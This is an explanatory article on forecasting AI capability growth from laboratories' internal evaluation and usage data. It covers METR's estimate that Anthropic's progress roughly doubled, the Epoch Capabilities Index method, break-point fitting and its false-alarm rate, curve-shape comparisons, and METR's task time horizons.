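# Forecasting AI capability growth from laboratories' internal usage and evaluation data

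## What the signals are and what a calibrated forecast is

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train the most capable AI models. Both companies use their models in their own research and keep records of this use in the form of test scores, success rates, usage logs and answers from staff. Forecasting AI capability growth from these records means using them to assign probabilities to statements about how capable the models will be at a later date. Outside forecasters have long worked on the same question using public test results, expert surveys and trends in computing power. The internal records are more recent and closer to the research, but few people can see them.

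OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its coding agents (AI models that write and run code on their own to finish a task) completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, 2026). Its models' scores also seem to be rising a little faster. The best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's in-house version of a capability index, which combines each model's results on many tests into one score, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the index, puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year. To forecast how capable its models will be in a year, OpenAI would have to work out how much of the rise comes from better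 models and whether the pace will hold, then choose a margin of error that reflects how sure it is.

### The kinds of internal signal

An internal signal is a measurement of AI progress taken inside a laboratory. There are four main kinds.

Benchmark scores of unreleased models are the most familiar. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a laboratory can run a new model on dozens of them months before the public hears of it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, used scores of this sort in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They included three internal models better than any that the public had seen, as Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recounts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that these extra points raised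 the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. (Acceleration here means the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period.)

One signal is success on real work, the share of a laboratory's own research tasks that agents finish without help. At OpenAI this share was 46% overall, but 79% for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing code for the software that runs finished models.

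Laboratories also track use and output. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. OpenAI counts agents as an input to research, alongside data, labour and computing power, and improved models as the output. This distinction matters to forecasters because a company can double its spending on agents without getting better models any sooner.

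Staff estimates are the last signal. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Such answers are easy to collect but hard to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and concluded that a staff survey in it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

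The laboratory can see all of this, down to the single failed task, while an invited auditor sees what the laboratory agrees to show. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how models are progressing, and interviews with researchers. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public mainly gets summaries, such as a percentage in a blog post or a multiple in a risk report. METR pointed out that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for acceleration, and a survey. None of this evidence was public, although Anthropic had shared some of it with METR in other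 joint work.

Some of this secrecy may be reasonable. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research and development. They accept that commercial sensitivity and staff privacy could justify showing certain metrics only to auditors or key government officials, and suggest that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. Even so, a forecaster outside the laboratory works with older data than one inside it, and usually cannot check how the laboratory produced its numbers.

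### From a signal to a forecast

A forecaster infers the underlying capability from an observation, estimates how fast that capability is changing, and then projects a future value or a date. Each step introduces a different error.

Some of the error in the observation itself is due to chance. If a laboratory graded 200 tasks and agents succeeded at 46% of them, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points. Grading more tasks would reduce this error, but it would not correct for a grader who regularly accepts broken code, because that mistake always raises the measured success rate.

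To infer capability from an observation, a forecaster must also judge whether the observation is relevant. Chan and colleagues observe that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and largely leave out other parts of research, such as generating ideas and deciding which to pursue. The test problems may also have been in the model's training data, in which case its score overstates its ability to solve new ones.

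Suppose two models are *T* years apart and their index scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of *s* points. The yearly rate is the difference in scores divided by *T*, and its standard error is √2 × *s* / *T*. With *s* = 2, the standard error is 1.4 points a year for models two years apart and 5.7 for models six months apart. The larger figure is more than a third of the rates that OpenAI and Epoch report. The most recent change in pace, which a forecaster most wants to know, is therefore the hardest to measure. The shape of the trend is also uncertain, and a one-off jump leads to a very different forecast for next year than a lasting speed-up does. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models can make a case for a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace.

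A projection depends on the choice of curve. A straight line through OpenAI's success rates for March and October reaches about 85% in October 2027 and 125% a year later, which is impossible. If the forecaster assumes that the odds of success grow by a constant factor each month, the results are about 84% and 97%. The two curves give similar results for a year and then diverge, so a good fit to the data so far is no reason to trust either of them for longer forecasts. Forecast dates are also sensitive to the assumed rate of growth. A target 30 index points above today's best model is 2.1 years away at 14 points a year, 1.8 years away at 16.4, and just over one year away at 28, twice the slower rate.

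### The metric and what it stands for

The question "Will agents complete more than 75% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2027?" is about a metric, and somebody at OpenAI will be able to look up the answer. It is harder to settle whether AI will be able to automate research at OpenAI by then, which is what the metric stands for. That requires a definition and a good deal of judgement, and informed people could still disagree afterwards.

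*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported fast growth in agent use, code and experiments, but cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with those metrics. For example, suppose coding takes up half of a project and agents make it ten times faster while everything else stays the same. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so it runs only about 1.8 times as fast.

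A forecaster can move from predicting a metric to predicting what it implies, provided that the second step gets its own probabilities. Suppose the success rate has an 80% chance of passing 75%, and automated research has a 40% chance of being possible if it does and a 5% chance if it does not. The probability that automated research is possible is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 33%. Quoting the 80% as the chance of automated research omits the harder step, which is estimating what the success rate implies. Chan and colleagues recommend combining several metrics because no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and one metric can offset the weaknesses of another.

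### Two senses of non-stationarity

Statisticians call a series non-stationary when its behaviour changes over time, so that its past is an unreliable guide to its future. In AI forecasting, the term covers two situations.

AI progress itself can speed up or slow down. A trend that fits 2024 and 2025 well will then predict 2026 poorly, however good the test is. METR's analysis of Anthropic's scores appears to show a speed-up, since the line becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. Progress could also slow down if computing power, data or research ideas ran short.

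In the other, the measure itself changes. OpenAI warned that, as its models improved, researchers may have changed which tasks they hand to agents. In its October figures, agents had success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference code. If a pool contained only these two kinds of task, increasing monitoring's share from 30% to 60% would raise the overall success rate from 41% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

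Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that further improvement barely raises their scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Saturation can cause the opposite error, hiding a real speed-up. Rodriguez relays a possible example from METR: scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even as AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

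A faster process and a shift in the mix of tasks can produce the same bend in a line on a chart. The forecaster should project a steeper trend if the process has sped up, but if the mix of tasks has shifted, the forecaster should correct the data and may have no reason to change the trend.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Given all these errors, an honest forecast is a range or a probability. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 events a 70% probability, about 35 should happen. If only 25 do, the forecasts were too confident.

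For ranges, the matching idea is interval coverage: the share of outcomes that land inside the stated interval. A 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Sharpness is how narrow the interval is. Imagine three forecasters who each give 90% intervals for 20 yearly gains on various capability indices:

| Forecaster | Typical 90% interval | Outcomes inside, of 20 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
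| A | 2 to 40 points | 18 | 90% |
| B | 12 to 18 points | 12 | 60% |
| C | 8 to 26 points | 18 | 90% |

B is the sharpest and the least reliable. A has the right coverage, but a company could hardly plan around an interval that runs from near-stagnation to more than double the current pace. C is the most useful because it has the same coverage as A with intervals half as wide. Scoring rules, which are formulas for grading forecasts, reward both correct coverage and narrow intervals.

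Twenty outcomes is a small sample. If the outcomes are independent, a forecaster whose true coverage is 90% would do as badly as B only about four times in 10,000, so B's failure is clear. But a forecaster whose true coverage is 80% would get 18 or more right about one time in five, so the records of A and C are weak evidence that their true coverage is 90%. Forecasters of AI rarely have even this many results. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

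Some intervals never resolve. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Later data may narrow that range, but no one will ever measure the true figure directly, so nobody can score the range as a hit or a miss.

### Why the forecasts matter for decisions

Laboratories have begun to write such quantities into their safety rules. The clearest case is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, sets a threshold for automated research and development that Anthropic can meet in either of two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two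 conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect, and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations, without significant AI contributions to the research.
- It must be plausible that the doubling comes substantially from the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, computing power or general productivity, such that a continued trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

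A footnote defines the doubling as one year of progress that would take two years at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring the gain of two baseline years, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The February 2026 version described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, so that the overall pace of progress stays the same. A probability of crossing the threshold given in March therefore refers to a slightly different event from one given in August.

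Because the threshold includes the word "expect", judging whether it has been met involves forecasting. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind those models is already over. Anthropic relied on this wording in November 2026, when it told investors that it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

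Several safeguards depend on that judgement. Anthropic plans ambitious projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers, comprehensive logs of critical development work that AI analyses for threats, and systematic alignment assessments, which test whether its models behave as intended. It also aims to be better than outside participants in its bug bounty programmes at finding weaknesses in its deployment safeguards. Anthropic has separately committed to delaying development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

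Much of this work takes time, so a poorly calibrated forecast can lead a laboratory to prepare too early or too late. Suppose that preparing a year early means a loss of 1 unit and being caught unprepared means a loss of 5. Preparing early is then worthwhile whenever the probability of crossing within the year exceeds 20%. If a laboratory puts that probability at 10%, but events it rates at 10% happen 30% of the time, it will wait and lose 1.5 units on average, instead of the 1 unit it would have lost by preparing.

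Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios and to spend less effort debating precise probabilities. This is sensible for a government drawing up contingency plans, since it can prepare for several futures at once. It helps a company less if the company's own policy sets a threshold at a factor of two, because the company still has to decide whether its expected rate of progress is above or below that threshold.

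## Benchmark indices and the estimated rate of progress

A single benchmark usually saturates too soon to show whether AI progress is speeding up. A capability index puts models and benchmarks from different periods on one scale, which gives forecasters a longer record. METR's published argument that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled relies heavily on such an index.

### How the index works

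Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published the method behind Epoch's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each AI model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The formula is:

expected score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The score levels off near 100% when capability is far above that point and near zero when it is far below. The curve is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

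Researchers observe only the scores, so they estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared errors between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores that testing every model on every benchmark would have produced.

The method can work with so many gaps because some models have scores on both old and new benchmarks. Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% on the old benchmark and model Z scores 50% on the new one, but the two models have no benchmark in common. Model Y scores 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new one. Since σ(2) is 0.88, Y's capability is 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore 4 units harder than the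 old one, and Z is 4 units more capable than X. Real data contain many such links, which partly disagree, so the fitted values are a compromise among them. To ensure enough links, Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

Links between benchmarks are weak when the models they share score near 0% or 100%. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 51% implies a capability gain of 0.04 units, while going from 97% to 98% implies 0.42, about ten times as much. Near these extremes, a few badly marked questions can therefore change a model's estimated capability substantially. Errors in a benchmark can also cap the score any model can reach, which hides progress among the best models. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well so far.

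The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or units. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, uses larger numbers. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), also from Epoch AI, matches the ECI by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one of the original units worth roughly 24 points.

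Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This yearly gain is about 13 ECI points, or roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula contains no dates, so it does not force the trend to be linear.

The index assumes that one number can describe a model. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores, so the assumption is a reasonable approximation. But some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which requires them to interpret images. A laboratory's position on the index therefore depends partly on which benchmarks are included. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

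### Why "twice as fast" depends on the scale

A claim that the pace of progress has doubled compares two rates, and the ratio of those rates is the same in ECI points as in the original units. But the comparison depends on whether a point represents the same amount of progress at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

Suppose we replace *C* with θ = e^*C* and *D* with δ = e^*D*. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, the expected score becomes θ / (θ + δ), which equals the original expected score for every model. If three models released a year apart have *C* equal to 1, 2 and 3, progress measured by *C* is steady. Their values of θ are 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second year's gain in θ is 2.7 times the first. We cannot use benchmark results to choose between the two scales because both predict the same scores.

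The choice of link function, the curve that converts capability into an expected score, raises a similar problem. Statisticians often use a curve based on the normal distribution in place of the sigmoid. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 90% and 99% on one benchmark:

| Link function | First gain | Second gain | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (logistic) | 2.20 | 2.40 | 1.09 |
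| Normal distribution (probit) | 1.28 | 1.04 | 0.82 |

Progress speeds up slightly with the sigmoid and slows down with the normal curve. The two curves are nearly proportional for scores between 10% and 90%, so most of the disagreement comes from very high and very low scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this is a concern for Anthropic's index because METR notes that the company's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

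The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares measuring AI capability to measuring temperature. A rise from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 2°C to 3°C, so the rate of temperature change is meaningful. It is much less clear that equal steps on an AI index represent equal gains in capability. The ECI's scale has some practical support, because Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, with an R² of 0.85. The sigmoid scale is thus a sensible convention, but any statement that progress has "doubled" is true only relative to that scale.

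### Anthropic's index and the ratio of slopes

Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, uses the same general method with different data. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method. Anthropic joins these results to Epoch's public dataset, but few scores connect the two, so AECI and ECI values are not directly comparable.

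To look for a change of pace, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time. When the two lines meet at the break date, the equation is:

index = *p* + *b* × *t* + *d* × max(0, *t* − *k*)

In this equation, *t* is time, *k* is the break date and *p* is the starting level. The index rises at rate *b* before the break and *b* + *d* after it, so the acceleration is (*b* + *d*) / *b*. If the index gained 10 points a year before the break and 19 after it, the acceleration would be 1.9.

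METR's main estimate is that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, as is common for ratios. In the example above, an error of 2 points in the earlier slope would change the result to 1.6 or 2.4.

A ratio of 1.9 means Anthropic's models gained in one year what would have taken 1.9 years at the earlier rate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's version of this comparison, that the past year's progress on benchmarks equalled the progress from October 2023 to October 2025. The ratio does not mean the models are twice as capable or that Anthropic's researchers get twice as much done.

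METR also varied the method, and Bot Mutiny reports the results. The table converts each ratio into the number of months that one year's progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Ratio | Months of earlier progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range across analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
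| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | 24 (16 to 36) |

The confidence interval reflects scatter in the scores under a fixed method. The range across analysis choices shows how much the result depends on the analyst's decisions, such as how to build the index or fit the trend. Every version gives a ratio above 1, which is decent evidence that the pace has risen, but the ratios range from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9, which would be a very large one.

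METR offers two possible explanations for why the estimated speed-up is 1.9 for Anthropic but 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is a correction and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If tuning inflated competitors' earlier scores, the slope before the break would be too steep in the pooled data, and 1.9 would be the better estimate for Anthropic.

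Catching up could have a similar effect. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI before its Mythos model. Suppose the industry's best models gain 14 points a year, and a laboratory 6 points behind them has been gaining at the same rate. If the laboratory draws level within a year, it gains 20 points, about 1.4 times its usual rate. It cannot repeat this the following year, because there is no gap left to close.

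Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland wrote to a House of Commons committee that the company broadly agrees with METR, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026). Anthropic's agreement is some evidence for METR's view because the company has seen all the data, but it is not an independent check.

### How well the estimate holds up

METR began its work at Anthropic in August 2026, ten months after the break date. By then, anyone choosing a break date could see most of the scores. Random scatter always makes some stretch of a series look steeper than the rest, and placing the break at the start of that stretch exaggerates the change.

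Ho and colleagues measured how often this kind of test gives a false alarm. They simulated benchmark results for models whose progress never sped up, let the computer choose the break date, and recorded an acceleration whenever the ratio of slopes passed a threshold. The false alarm rate averaged 38%, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. With moderate noise, the test took two to three months to detect a real doubling in the rate of progress that affected all models.

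Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that progress has sped up, and uses a test that detects 90% of real accelerations but also gives a positive result in 38% of cases where there was none. After a positive result, the probability of an acceleration rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.266), or about 50%. METR used different data and reported an interval that excludes 1, so its false alarm rate may be much lower. The simulation is still a good reason to look for other evidence before accepting a ratio of slopes.

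The estimate also relies on few models. METR had three unreleased models, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as Models 2, 3 and 4. Their training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope, and these three helped raise the estimate from Anthropic's published 1.7 to 1.9. They come from one company within about three months, so they probably share many methods and much of their training data. If so, an error that affects one is likely to affect the others, and the three provide less information than three unrelated models would.

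Unreleased models are also hard to date. They have no release date, so an analyst might use the end of training instead. Suppose the analyst dates released models by their release, three months after training ends. An unreleased model that finished training in October 2026 would then appear three months too early compared with the others. Twelve months after the break, the chart would show 15 months of progress, a ratio of 1.25 between those two points even with no speed-up. Using the end of training for every model would remove this error. So would comparing the recent internal models with earlier internal ones, but METR's only other unreleased model dates from 2022.

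The base period could be unrepresentative too. METR says it could be overstating the acceleration because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and it lists reasons why. If Anthropic's normal rate were 20% higher than the measured one, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The industry as a whole was not slow in those years. When Ho and colleagues ran their test on real data, they found a break in spring 2024, after which the best models gained 0.689 units a year, compared with 0.352 before, a ratio of 1.95. METR's judgement that the pace has doubled compares the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which starts at about the time of that break, when the industry was already progressing fast.

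The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) report METR's caution that the speed-up may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to messier ones. Training on such tasks is also easier, since the same automatic check can provide the reward. Two valid indices can give different rates of progress if they weight tasks differently. If a year's work improves a model by 20 points on coding and 10 points on everything else, an index that gives coding 70% of the weight would rise by 17 points, and one that gives it 30% would rise by 13.

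The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks, and that forecasts based on ECI scores greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research work. He objects mainly to using the index as a proxy for performance on such work, which leaves open whether index scores have accelerated. METR, however, mentions that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

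### Epoch's comparison of curve shapes

Fitting two lines assumes that progress changed pace on one date and was steady before and after it. Epoch AI tested this assumption against others in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Between them were two lines with a break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several smooth curves that bend upwards. (Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer.)

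A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it used expanding-window cross-validation. It first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models, then added one observation at a time and refitted the curves until it reached the end of the data. Epoch chose in advance to focus on errors over the six months after each cutoff. It also removed small parts of the data to see whether a different curve would come out best.

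| Measure | Did progress speed up? | Best-fitting curve |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Yes | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| METR's 50% time horizon (logarithm) | Yes | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Combined mathematics index | Yes | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| WeirdML V2 index | No | One straight line |

The conclusions did not change when Epoch varied which models it included and how it treated the gaps between releases. On the three measures where progress sped up, reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that laboratories have not focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. Epoch also had only about a year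 of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the rate of progress.

For each measure that sped up, several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the separate lines. Epoch therefore concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate. This matters mainly for longer forecasts. Take a straight line and a hyperbola that both currently rise at 14 points a year, and suppose the hyperbola reaches infinity in four years:

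| Years ahead | Gain on the straight line | Gain on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 19 |
| 2 | 28 | 56 |
| 3 | 42 | 168 |

Epoch's best-fitting curve also benefits from hindsight. In June 2024 no laboratory had released a reasoning model, so a forecaster could not have known to draw a second line. The next such change might be just as hard to anticipate.

Epoch and METR found different accelerations. Epoch compared reasoning models with their predecessors, so the speed-up it found began in 2024. METR's began in October 2025, when reasoning models were already standard. Epoch's result therefore shows that the pace of progress can change, but it does not confirm that it changed a second time at Anthropic.

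### A single jump or a lasting speed-up

A temporary boost can look like a lasting acceleration for some time. Suppose progress continues at its old rate except for one jump halfway through the year after the break date. If models are spread evenly over that year and a long record fixes the earlier slope, fitting two joined lines gives a ratio of later to earlier slope of about 1 + 1.125*J*, where *J* is the size of the jump in years of earlier progress. A six-month jump gives a ratio of about 1.6, and a jump of nine and a half months gives about 1.9.

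Mythos was a jump of roughly this kind. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of its results, reports a gain of more than eight months of progress in two months, a little over six months more than the old trend. By this calculation, Mythos alone could account for a ratio of about 1.6, close to the 1.7 that Anthropic had published before METR added the newest internal models.

More computing power could produce such a jump. Todd notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. Todd also notes that an unusually large training run brings future progress forward without raising the long-term rate. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, five times the training compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units. This is half a year of progress at 0.55 units a year, and nearly the size of the Mythos jump. However, METR had access to Anthropic's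 compute records and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

The newer models are the best evidence for a lasting change. If Mythos had been a single jump, later models would have returned to the old slope, and adding them would have left the ratio about the same or lowered it slightly, but it rose to 1.9. Mowshowitz's conclusion that this rules out a single jump is too strong, because the evidence is three models from one company, and a mismatch of a few months in their dates could produce a rise of this size. The result still makes a lasting speed-up more likely than it was when only the released models were public.

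Even a real speed-up might not last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that if recent gains come from scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), the pace depends on how long laboratories can keep scaling it up, probably not much more than a year. If the gains come mainly from letting models use more computing power when they answer, progress could soon return to its pre-2024 rate. METR instead attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. That effect could grow as the models improve.

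The next few models will help to separate these possibilities, though slowly. Suppose the AECI behaved like the ECI, with an old rate of 14 points a year and a standard error of 2 points for each model. New models would gain 14 points a year after a single jump and about 27 after a lasting speed-up. A rate estimated from two models released six months apart would have a standard error of 5.7 points a year, so the two possibilities would be just over two standard errors apart. It would be harder to tell a steady ratio of 1.9 from one that had risen to 2.5, because the rates would differ by only about 8 points a year. With models a year apart, the standard error would fall to 2.8, which is small enough to detect that difference too.

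## The length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon expresses a model's capability in human working time, which is easier to understand than a score of 150 on an unfamiliar capability index. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and reported that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

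The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours, and a program scores each answer. According to METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR sets the human times by paying professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, then taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically collected about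 four attempts per task, but had no usable measurement for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate for those.

The human times can be too long or too short. METR's contractors have never seen the project before, so they need longer than an engineer who works on it every day, and METR thinks its times are probably too long. Leaving out failed attempts shortens the times, because the slowest people are the most likely to give up. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is very small and biased. If every task's time were double the true value, every horizon would be doubled and the growth rate would still be correct, but if only the long tasks had this error, the growth rate would be wrong too.

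METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools, adjusts this setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task. These repeated runs add less information than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

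The next step is to fit a logistic curve to the results:

*p*(*t*) = σ(α − β × log₂ *t*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability index. α is the model's ability, and β is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. This formula measures difficulty by human time, unlike the index. The curve crosses 50% where α equals β × log₂ *t*, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

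METR calculates the margin of error with a bootstrap. It randomly resamples runs, tasks and families of similar tasks from its data, with replacement, then refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes (METR, 2026). The interval accounts for chance in which tasks METR included, but not for errors in the human completion times or in the shape of the curve.

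### Why the 50% and 80% horizons differ

On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both numbers come from the same curve. For any success rate *q*:

*t_q* = *t*₅₀ × 2^(−ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) / β)

The 50% horizon is nearly 11 times the 80% horizon, which implies a slope β of about 0.4, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a third. With a β of 0.6 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 58 minutes. A small error in β therefore changes the 80% horizon substantially.

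If β is the same for all models, the 50% and 80% horizons keep a constant ratio and double at the same rate. METR reports that the two trends are very similar. Opus 4.5 was an exception: it set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. This could be a real difference in reliability or noise in one model's slope. Nguyen and Fithian's results favour noise as a general explanation, because a version of the curve with one slope for all models predicted new results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

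METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Naam gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. If the 50% horizon remained four times as long as the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon after two more doublings.

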